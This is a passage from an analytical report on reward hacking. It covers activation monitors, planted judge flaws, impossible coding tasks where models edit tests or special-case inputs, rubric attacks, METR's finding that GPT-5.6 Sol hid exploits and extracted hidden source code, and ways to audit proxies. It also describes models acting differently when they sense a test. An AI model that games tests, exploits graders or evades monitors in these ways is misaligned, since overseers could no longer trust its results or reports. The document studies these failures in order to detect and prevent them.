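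The 2025 study also uses the distance as a penalty during training, which improved results in GPT-4's comparisons. But the low share of outliers in those runs is not separate evidence of success, because training was pushing that distance down. Developers who optimise against a detector need a different one to check the result.

Other researchers monitor the policy's internal activations instead of the reward model's. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tunes one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. It records both copies' activations as they generate text and uses them to estimate whether new text involves hacking. Such a monitor could flag hacking before an answer is complete, but its training examples may not resemble the hacks a policy finds on its own.

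*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) looks for general concepts instead, such as taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of evaluation. It finds a direction in the activations for each concept from 60 pairs of sentences that differ only in that concept. Each direction correctly classified all 20 further pairs, but with so few pairs the true accuracy could be as low as about 86%. Classifying sentences about deception is also a different task from recognising a policy that is gaming its reward.

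*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies monitors of this kind only while the model is in use, to redirect it when they detect hacking. It never trains the model against them, so the policy does not learn to evade them during training.

### When the reference is also a proxy

The main objection to all these comparisons is that the reference is itself a proxy. If the panel is wrong, the exploitation rate counts good answers as gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference but not as the truth, and they compared it with human graders. Medical and science experts gave about 3,200 verdicts in each field on whether answers met particular criteria. The table shows each judge's *macro-F1* against these verdicts, which is the average of one score for passes and one for fails. Each score accounts for both missed cases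 and false alarms.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous verdict of the panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel agrees with the experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks, so perfect agreement is not a realistic standard. The experts also ranked the weak judge below the rest, which supports the main comparison between weak and strong judges. But the strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so these figures give no reason to assume that the panel is right when it rejects 15% to 28% of that judge's new credits. Some of this remaining exploitation may be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges.

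The unanimous verdict also agrees with the experts no better than a single judge's verdict does, which is expected if the three judges share many of their errors. This weakens the claim that the exploitation rates are lower limits. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit leaves out some real mistakes, but it also counts cases where all three are wrong. If a fifth of the unanimous rejections were mistaken, the final rate in medicine would drop from 65% to 52%.

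Mistakes of this kind would explain the rise in the rate only if the panel became less accurate as the policy changed. The comparison with experts can't rule this out, because it used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo under different rubrics. In the medical run with the weak judge, answers became about four times as long. If the panel began to miss facts in long answers, it would wrongly reject more credits late in training.

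Experts could test this on the trained policy. They could take new credits that the panel rejected, from an early checkpoint and a late one, and decide whether each answer meets the criterion without knowing either judge's verdict. With 400 cases from each checkpoint, they could estimate the share of these rejections that were mistaken to within about 5 percentage points. Separately, repeating the training runs would show how much the results vary between runs. Mahmoud and colleagues could afford only one run for each setting, and their error margins reflect only the choice of test prompts.

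## Tests built so that gaming shows

A reference judge can be wrong about a trained policy's answers, so analysts have to interpret any gap between the reference judge's score and the training score. They can avoid part of this problem by using tests whose right answer they know in advance. For example, a high score on a task with no honest solution is evidence of gaming. Analysts can also add a flaw to a judge themselves, so that they know exactly which part of each score comes from the flaw.

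### Deliberately faulty rewards in 2022

In a simulation, researchers can write down the true reward and then train on a faulty version of it, called a proxy. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine proxies in four tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right components the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with another, such as commute time with average speed, or measured traffic only near a merge. They trained policies of many sizes, with parameter counts varying by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward each policy earned.

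Larger policies earned less true reward with five of the nine proxies, and in four of these cases the drop was sudden. In the traffic task, small policies let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger policies stopped the car on the ramp, as in *Correlated Proxies*. This change was hard to predict from the smaller policies' results, so Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to catch reward hacking. A high correlation did not prevent it either, since the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases they examined.

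They also varied other forms of optimisation pressure, including training time. One Atari proxy did no harm as policies got larger, but training on it for longer first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

These policies were tiny compared with language models. In the version of the traffic task that rewarded speed, the trusted baseline policy had a single hidden layer of four units. The true reward is also known only because the researchers chose it. In the insulin task, they defined it as the expected cost to a patient with little money. Larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers assumed that an emergency visit cost $1,350 and a unit of insulin cost $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger policies' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented, though a patient who cared only about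 health would have preferred those policies.

### Planting a flaw in the judge

A language-model judge has many flaws at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a policy has exploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* introduces CHERRL, a test environment that adds one known flaw to an ordinary judge. The training score is

$$P = R + \alpha b$$

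where R is the ordinary judge's score, b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it does not, and α is the size of the bonus. With α at 0.5, an average gap of 0.3 between P and R means that 60% of answers contain the feature. The ordinary judge may have biases of its own, but they affect P and R equally and cannot widen the gap.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In separate runs on each set, they planted one of four flaws: a preference for certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular output format. Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. The researchers count gaming as starting at the first step where both the gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature pass set thresholds. The table gives the most common result across 12 pairs of thresholds.

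| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The *odds ratio* compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers. On both sets of tasks, the model found a flaw sooner in training when its feature was more strongly associated with success. The researchers suggest that ordinary training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers that contain it. The pattern is clear but rests on six runs. If the order were random, both sets would match the prediction 1 time in 36.

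The policy did not learn to exploit the preference for blessings on the instruction tasks or for the output format on the health tasks. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare at the start of training. This is plausible because GRPO learns from differences between answers in a group. If one answer in a thousand contains a feature, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will include it. The two runs therefore don't show that the flaws were harmless, since a different starting policy, or the same one trained for longer, might have learned to exploit them.

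Once gaming began, it usually spread fast, except with the output format. Qwen3-4B produced that format correctly only 66% of the time even when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A flaw can therefore stay nearly unused because the policy cannot yet exploit it, and a more capable policy might exploit it sooner.

The damage depended on the flaw and on how the researchers measured it. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without a planted flaw scored 47.4. Policies that exploited the preferences for blessings and certain words scored 43.2 and 44.4, losing most of the benefit of training, while the one that learned self-praise fell to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, the policy that learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored 10.5, above the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted flaw. The researchers suggest that the benchmark's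 judge may reward some of the same features. An outside benchmark can therefore fail to show gaming that a planted flaw makes obvious.

Knowing when gaming began also makes it possible to grade detectors. The researchers gave an AI agent the training logs without the ordinary judge's scores or any information about the planted flaw. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what was changing and searched for the step where the change began. The best version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average, while simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

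### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, which are often smaller and less consistent. Every answer with the planted feature receives a bonus of 0.5, which is large when the researchers count any ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. In some settings, they also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and models still learned the features associated with success sooner, though even 0.3 is a large reward for a stock phrase.

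The results in the table suggest that some natural flaws could be easier to find. Judges often favour features that good answers tend to have, such as length, and a model in training should discover these sooner than self-praise. Gaming does occur without a planted flaw, as it did when Xia and colleagues trained the same model on an ordinary chat rubric.

Natural flaws are also common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit in which AI agents looked for exploits in 1,968 command-line tasks and found that 323 (16%) could be hacked. Another audit found 219 flaws in ten agent benchmarks. Both audits were deliberate searches, so their counts don't establish how many of the flaws a model would find during ordinary training. Planted flaws are more useful for comparing detectors or learning what speeds up discovery than for predicting when gaming will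 begin under a judge whose flaws weren't planted.

### Coding tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests finished models instead of training new ones. It starts with coding tasks from two established benchmarks: 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. Each task has a written specification and a set of tests, which a language model alters to contradict the specification. In the *one-off* version, it changes the expected result of one test. In the *conflicting* version, it adds a copy of a test with a different expected result, so that the tests also contradict each other.

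For the software repairs, they discarded an altered task if the original correct solution, or no change at all, still passed its tests. They told each model to follow the specification and to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. A model that passes has therefore violated the specification.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible one-off software repairs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%. GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting repairs but only 2.9% of the short one-off problems. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from the rest. On the conflicting repairs, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods.

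The check on the tasks is strong but incomplete. If a specification is ambiguous, a different legitimate solution might pass an altered test that the original solution fails. This matters less for the conflicting version, because no consistent program can give two different results for the same input. Even there, a pass doesn't show why the model followed the altered test. Zhong and colleagues describe a model that justified doing so as "backward compatibility", and they could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

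A fail is harder to interpret than a pass, because the model may have stopped as instructed or may have tried to cheat and failed. A low pass rate therefore doesn't prove that a model is trustworthy. Even a high pass rate doesn't measure how often the model cheats on ordinary tasks, most of which it can solve legitimately.

The rates also depend heavily on the setting. On the short conflicting problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a prompt that told it to stop if the tests were wrong. On the software repairs, a similar change lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. In the standard setting, an agent that stopped still received more turns and reports of failed tests. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by flagging the task for a person, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding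 the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing but lowered performance on the original tasks.

### Capability and test awareness

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, which fits the pattern in Pan's simulations. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 54% and 48% of the one-off repairs, less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Differences in training may therefore outweigh differences in capability. In Mahmoud's medical runs and in *Scaling Laws*, larger policies did not clearly exploit the reward more than smaller ones. None of these studies compared enough sizes of one model to detect the sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw.

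A model might also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Wang and colleagues argue that large models can reason about how people evaluate them. A model that recognised a contradictory test as a trap could avoid cheating on it and still cheat in ordinary work, which would make its measured cheating rate too low. The rate could also be too high if a model mistook the task for a puzzle where the goal was to pass by any means. Changes in prompt wording affected behaviour, which shows that small cues matter, but those prompts changed the instructions as well as the appearance of the task, so they don't measure test awareness.

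Impossible tasks can also occur by accident in real benchmarks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* notes that OpenAI audited 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. As a check, analysts could mix such naturally faulty tasks with deliberately altered ones in an ordinary queue of work, keep the instructions the same and compare the cheating rates. A model might also pass a naturally faulty task because it had seen the accepted solution in training, so the faulty tasks would need to be recent.

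### Weak answers written for the rubric

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, apply the idea of an impossible task to rubrics that language models write. Each of their 169 tasks combines a small set of documents with a question that presses for a conclusion the documents don't support. A *certificate* lists what an honest answer must acknowledge and which claims it may not make. The test has four steps:

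1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible, honest or not.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest answer against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the attacking answer against the certificate.

The attack succeeds if its answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one. One task requires the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents report no prevention trials. The rubric gave full credit on one criterion for an answer of 0.0%, treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. An attacking answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

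Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 tasks. Attacks succeeded against 8% of the rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, 10–11% of those by three versions of GPT-5.6 and 26% of those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. When three models wrote new rubrics for these tasks, the attack success rates for those models fell by 8 to 16 points. Selection could explain part of the drop, since new rubrics will tend to do better on tasks chosen because earlier ones failed.

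A generic rubric that asked for decisive, well-cited answers failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and seven of the eleven models did no better. The task-specific criteria may have shown the attacker which unsupported claim to make. With an added prompt sentence about using the evidence faithfully, Opus 5's failure rate fell from 36% to 22%, though the difference could be due to chance. Rubrics written directly from the certificates never failed in 45 tasks, but this was almost guaranteed because the final check used the same certificates.

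The certificate is known in advance, but a model still has to judge whether each answer violates it. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacking answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the model that made this final check. The attack success rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The main results all rely on Claude Opus 5, the most lenient of the three, so another checker might have found many more failures. The final check also affects the success rate more than the scores do. Across 2,100 attacks with complete records, 522 answers violated the certificate, and 514 of these also scored at least as high as the honest answer. The coding tasks have an advantage here because a program that runs tests leaves much less room for checkers to disagree.

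A successful attack shows that a capable writer can exploit a weakness in the rubric on purpose, but not that a policy in training would find it. Qin and colleagues therefore ran a small trial without an attacker. For 18 of the hard tasks, a model that could not see the rubric wrote five answers, and the rubric selected the best. In five tasks, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have selected an honest one. In each of the other 13, the rubric selected an honest answer. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 20%, and picking the best of five applies far less optimisation pressure than training does.

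### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can attack a rubric to find its weaknesses and fix them before a policy trains on it. The RubricArmor method, from *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), automates this process. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the defective answer loses points and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

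For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. The attacking answer names Paris but places it in Asia, so the repair adds a criterion for the location. Most repairs sharpen existing criteria instead of adding new ones. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score, using nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Repaired rubrics were right 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired ones and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. Most of the gain therefore depends on having a concrete bad answer that the current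 rubric fails to catch.

They then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 user queries and evaluated them on three outside benchmarks. RubricArmor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen2.5-3B's win rate, corrected for answer length, was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training on unrepaired rubrics and 24.3% after training on repaired ones. The best competing method reached 22.8%.

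The gain therefore holds under an outside evaluation, but it is modest. In the 15 comparisons, RubricArmor never led the best competing method by more than 1.6 points. The comparisons also overlap, because some score the same answers with and without a correction for length or style. GPT-4.1 judged all three benchmarks, and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, was the verifier for the rubrics, so the two may miss the same flaws.

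Yang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that better benchmark scores are only indirect evidence that the policies gamed their rubrics less. In their main experiments, the same model wrote, attacked and repaired the rubrics, so a defect that it does not detect would survive every round. An attacker from another model family could test the finished rubrics. If it succeeded nearly as often against them as against the unrepaired versions, the method would mainly have protected the rubrics against its own attacker.

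## Auditing a decision pipeline from goal to outcome

Attacking a rubric tests only one part of a decision pipeline. A company can fix every criterion and still pursue the wrong goal, combine the scores badly, or adopt an option far outside the range it has checked. An audit checks each stage of the pipeline in order for gaps.

| Stage | Question | Check | Sign of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | What do the people responsible want, in words that mention no score? | Have them judge real cases without seeing the scores | They prefer cases with lower scores |
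| Choosing components | What do they want that no component measures? | Ask whether higher scores could make up for losing it completely | They answer no, and nothing protects it |
| Measuring | Would another method give the same scores? | Measure a sample again in a different way, starting with the winner | The winner loses much of its lead |
| Aggregating | Which losses does the rule accept in exchange for which gains? | Try other weights and rules, and track each component as the total rises | One component keeps falling while the total rises |
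| Selecting | Does the score still rank options correctly near the top? | Compare the highest-scoring options on a reference measure | The two rankings agree for ordinary options but not at the top |
| Acting | What does the chosen option do in practice? | Read a random sample of its actions | It earns points in ways nobody intended |
| Observing outcomes | Did the change improve the goal? | Compare with a random group that did not get the change | The score improves and the outcome does not |

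### Goal, components and measurements

An auditor has nothing to check the support desk's scores against if its managers describe their goal as "more closed tickets and higher ratings". The managers need to name the result they want, such as "customers' problems solved for good", which the auditor can check by phoning some customers and asking whether their problems stayed solved.

Large organisations have goals at several levels. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a report on a workshop with staff from seven online platforms, distinguish four:

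- company goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users
- team goals over 6 to 12 months
- the test results that decide whether a feature launches, usually after one or two weeks
- the terms in the ranking formula, such as the predicted chance of a click

Someone who says that a platform "maximises engagement" could mean any of these. An auditor can write down the measure in use at each level and ask for evidence that it serves the level above. Even revenue and daily users are measures, so the auditor also needs a statement of what the platform is meant to do for people.

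To find serious omissions, auditors can use a condition from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*. An unscored attribute meets the condition if it is above its minimum today and every possible state with it at its minimum is worse than today's. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, full optimisation drives every unscored attribute to its minimum, so the outcome must then be worse than today's state. Their own condition for harm required a goal that can fall without limit, but Neth's does not. For the desk, auditors can ask the managers whether faster replies could make up for never paying a refund that the company owes. If the managers say no, refunds need a component, a floor or at least regular monitoring.

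Auditors will also want to know which attributes conflict, because optimisation is likely to sacrifice one for another. Cunningham and colleagues warn that examining only the options a system has already selected can give a misleading answer. Suppose that posts can be engaging, accurate, both or neither, and that these four types are equally common. If a feed shows all posts except those with neither quality, engagement and accuracy will have a correlation of −0.5 among the posts shown, even though they are uncorrelated among all posts. The auditor therefore needs a sample that includes rejected options.

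At the measuring stage, the desk could link repeat tickets from the same customer and count problems instead of tickets. If the other policies' scores stayed the same, E would lose first place once its score for tickets closed fell from 95 to below about 87, and it would also fall behind C if that score fell below 75. E's figures are the most important to check, because the option with the highest score is more likely to have errors in its favour. The rating needs a different check, since customers who answer a survey may not be typical. The desk could pick customers at random and follow up with those who don't reply.

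### Running the checks on the support desk

A common way to test an aggregation rule is to change the weights and see whether the winner changes. With equal weights, the desk's five policies score 60.0, 65.0, 68.3, 74.3 and 78.3, so E still wins. In the next table, the weight on the rating varies while the other two weights stay in their original ratio of 5 to 2.

| Weight on rating | Policy selected |
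|---|---|
| Up to 0.47 | E |
| 0.47 to 0.60 | D |
| 0.60 to 0.76 | C |
| Above 0.76 | B |

Doubling the original weight of 0.3 would select D, but by less than a tenth of a point. An analyst who tried a few moderate changes would conclude that the choice of E was robust. It is robust to those changes only because tickets closed and speed both favour haste.

Tracking each component is more revealing. From B to E, the total rises from 66.6 to 80.5 while the rating falls from 72 to 50, and the company can see this without outcome data. But a falling component does not always mean the goal is suffering. From B to C, the rating also falls, by 2 points, while the share of problems still solved after 30 days rises by 2.

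A floor set slightly below the current level allows small losses but not large ones. Suppose the desk now uses policy A, rated 70, and the managers will accept a loss of up to five points. A floor of 65 rules out D and E, and C, the best policy for the goal, has the highest total among the rest. The managers could have set this floor without the 30-day figures, but they would have been somewhat lucky that it led to C. If they had accepted a loss of eight points, the floor would have been 62 and the desk would have chosen D.

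For the selection stage, the company can compare the order of the totals with the order of the 30-day outcomes, using Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks and n is the number of policies. Among A, B and C the two orders are the same, so ρ is +1. Among all five, the ranks differ by 2 for each of A, B, C and D and by 4 for E. The squares add up to 32, and ρ is 1 − 192/120, or −0.6.

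Neither correlation is strong evidence on its own. If the two orders were unrelated, the correlation would be +1 one time in six with three policies, and −0.6 or lower about as often with five. It is more useful to compare E directly with A, the policy it would replace. E keeps 41% of problems solved, while A keeps 55%.

To check the acting stage, someone has to read the tickets. If E closes one ticket in ten without solving the problem and then also closes the customer's next ticket, a random sample of 30 cases has a 96% chance of including at least one such pair. The company could also add a few test tickets that have no honest solution, like the impossible coding tasks.

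### What the tidy table hides

The table gives each outcome as an exact figure, but a real desk would have to estimate it from a sample. The company would need about 85 tickets from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the 21-point difference between C and E at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 9,300 from each to detect the 2-point difference between B and C.

The outcomes also arrive late. If the desk changed its policy every week, it would adopt about four more before learning how the first one had done.

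A policy can game a floor too. Suppose E starts sending its survey only after easy tickets, and its rating rises from 50 to 65. It now passes the floor and its total rises to 85, although it solves no more problems than before. To notice this, the company would need a second rating from customers the policy does not help choose.

Neth considers the simplest response to these problems, which is to keep optimising until things get worse and then stop. This assumes that people can tell whether the goal is improving. They may not be able to when the effects are delayed, and any decline they do see may have a cause other than the optimisation.

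### Randomised holdouts

A *holdout* separates the effect of a change from everything else that happens at the same time. The company keeps a random group of customers on the old policy and later compares their outcomes with everyone else's. Suppose the desk moves from A to C in the same month that a faulty product makes problems harder to solve, which lowers the solved share by 10 points under either policy. A before-and-after comparison shows a fall from 55% to 52%. The holdout group, still on A, is at 45%, so C's actual advantage is 7 points.

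The desk should assign customers, rather than individual tickets, to groups. If it assigned tickets, a customer whose problem wasn't solved under policy E could open a new ticket and get help under policy A, and the problem would count as solved for both policies.

Holdouts matter most when early and late effects differ. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on this from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. In three of its examples, the effect reversed direction over time.

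| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook dropped some content-quality terms from the ranking for a random group | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Activity down after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

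Most of the workshop's participants did not think reversals were common. In an analysis of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Researchers at Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

This evidence is reassuring about ordinary changes but less so about those an audit is meant to find. The participants agreed that reversals are more likely with content quality, aggressive monetisation and some pricing tests. Content quality is also often omitted from objectives because clicks are much easier to count. Two months may also be too short, since the loss at Facebook appeared somewhere between one month and two years. Sigerson and colleagues add that teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so long-running experiments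 are not representative.

Holdouts have limits. Some companies keep updating the new version during the experiment, so the final difference reflects a series of changes. Holdouts also cannot detect a harm that reaches both groups of users. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long-term tests of chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on the people who post.

### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

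Few organisations can wait two years to see the result of every decision, so they look for a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome. They need a measure where changes that raise it also raise the long-term outcome, which they can check using past experiments. A correlation across users isn't enough to show this. For example, people with a lot of free time click more today and are also more likely to be active next year, but getting someone to click more doesn't give them more free time.

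Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. This comes to

$$\text{proxy quality} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(\Delta^N,\,\Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\text{noise variance}}{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta^P)}}}$$

where Δᴺ and Δᴾ are the true effects on the long-term outcome and the proxy, both of which vary from one experiment to the next. The numerator is high if the proxy moves with the outcome. The denominator is large if the proxy's measured effects are mostly noise.

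The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose metric X has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome, but its noise variance is three times the variance of its true effects. Metric Y has a true correlation of 0.5, and its noise variance is a quarter of the variance of its true effects. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.45, so Y is better. With ten times as many users, each metric's noise variance falls to a tenth and the qualities become 0.70 and 0.49, so X is better.

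Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. If the treatment group happens to contain more heavy users, both the proxy and the long-term outcome will look better, even if the change did nothing. In a simulated example from the paper, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects, so the measured effects have a correlation of about 0.53. In practice, many of the proxies that the researchers examined had noise correlations of around 0.6 with the long-term outcome.

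Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate the noise within each experiment and remove it statistically. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simpler remedy that randomly splits each experiment's users into two halves. The analyst estimates the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on the long-term outcome from the other, so chance differences no longer shift both estimates in the same direction.

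Tripuraneni's team tested their method on 307 experiments from an industrial recommendation system. They combined three metrics into a proxy, with weights that depended on each experiment's size, and evaluated it on experiments they had not used for fitting. The agreement score counts how often the proxy and the long-term measure gave significant results in the same direction, minus how often they contradicted each other, scaled to a maximum of 1.

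| Proxy | Experiments with a significant result | Agreement score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Metric 1 | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Metric 1 seldom gives a clear result but is fairly trustworthy when it does, while metric 2 gives clear results more often but is less trustworthy. Combining them works better than using either alone, but the combined proxy's quality is still low, at 0.30. If effects are normally distributed and centred near zero, as the paper assumes, the proxy and the true long-term effect would have the same sign only about 60% of the time. That figure includes many tiny effects that no one would act on, so decisions based on significant results should be more reliable.

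The method assumes that new experiments resemble the old ones, and optimisation can break this assumption. A participant in the 2026 workshop gave an example of what Sigerson and colleagues call "metric gaming". A team finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends every user a notification each seventh day. The support desk could have a similar problem. Even if the share of problems still solved after 7 days had always predicted the 30-day share, a policy could raise the 7-day figure by telling customers to wait ten days before writing again. Past experiments would not reveal this problem, because none of them included such a policy. The company would have to keep measuring some 30-day outcomes for as long as it used the 7-day figure.

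### One model, three scoring rules

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered cheating at the measuring stage when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

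| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out of the data | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The same runs give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on how cheating is counted. Counting it as failure makes sense for judging whether the model does what people ask, but understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon, which is why the interval is so wide.

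METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond the state of the art mainly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

All three estimates also depend on detection, because a run with undetected cheating counts as an ordinary result whichever rule METR applies. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. An audit that tracks only the number of detected cases would record that drop as an improvement.

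### More code, few more releases

A score can rise much faster than the outcome without anyone gaming it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on the code-hosting site GitHub who began using AI coding tools. The table shows the estimated combined effect of all the tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents. A *commit* is a bundle of related code changes, and a *pull request* asks other developers to review changes before they become part of the project.

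| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company that measured productivity by commits would report a 180% gain, while releases rose by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. AI tools write code quickly, but people still have to review it and manage the releases. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI tools' output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For example, if a single stage with this elasticity depended equally on both, 2.8 times as much code with the same human effort would raise output by only 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

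An auditor could look for signs of gaming in the same data. If developers were splitting their work to inflate the commit count, each commit would contain less code. Lines of code increased 17.3-fold and commits only 2.8-fold, so the average commit probably grew. Splitting is therefore an unlikely explanation, although some of the extra lines could be padding. A growing queue of pull requests awaiting review would be more direct evidence of a bottleneck.

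The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so this was not a randomised experiment. The researchers compared each developer with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who were using AI privately. They found no difference in trends before adoption and ran placebo tests with coding tools that don't use AI. These checks make the broad pattern credible, but they can't rule out that people adopted the tools just as they were about to write more code.

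Releases are also an intermediate outcome. The number of new apps grew to varying degrees in three of the four marketplaces studied and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use.

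### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts in its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, uses internal documents to describe what followed. The public goal was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. The documents also show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had been declining, and staff feared that people would stop using the site.

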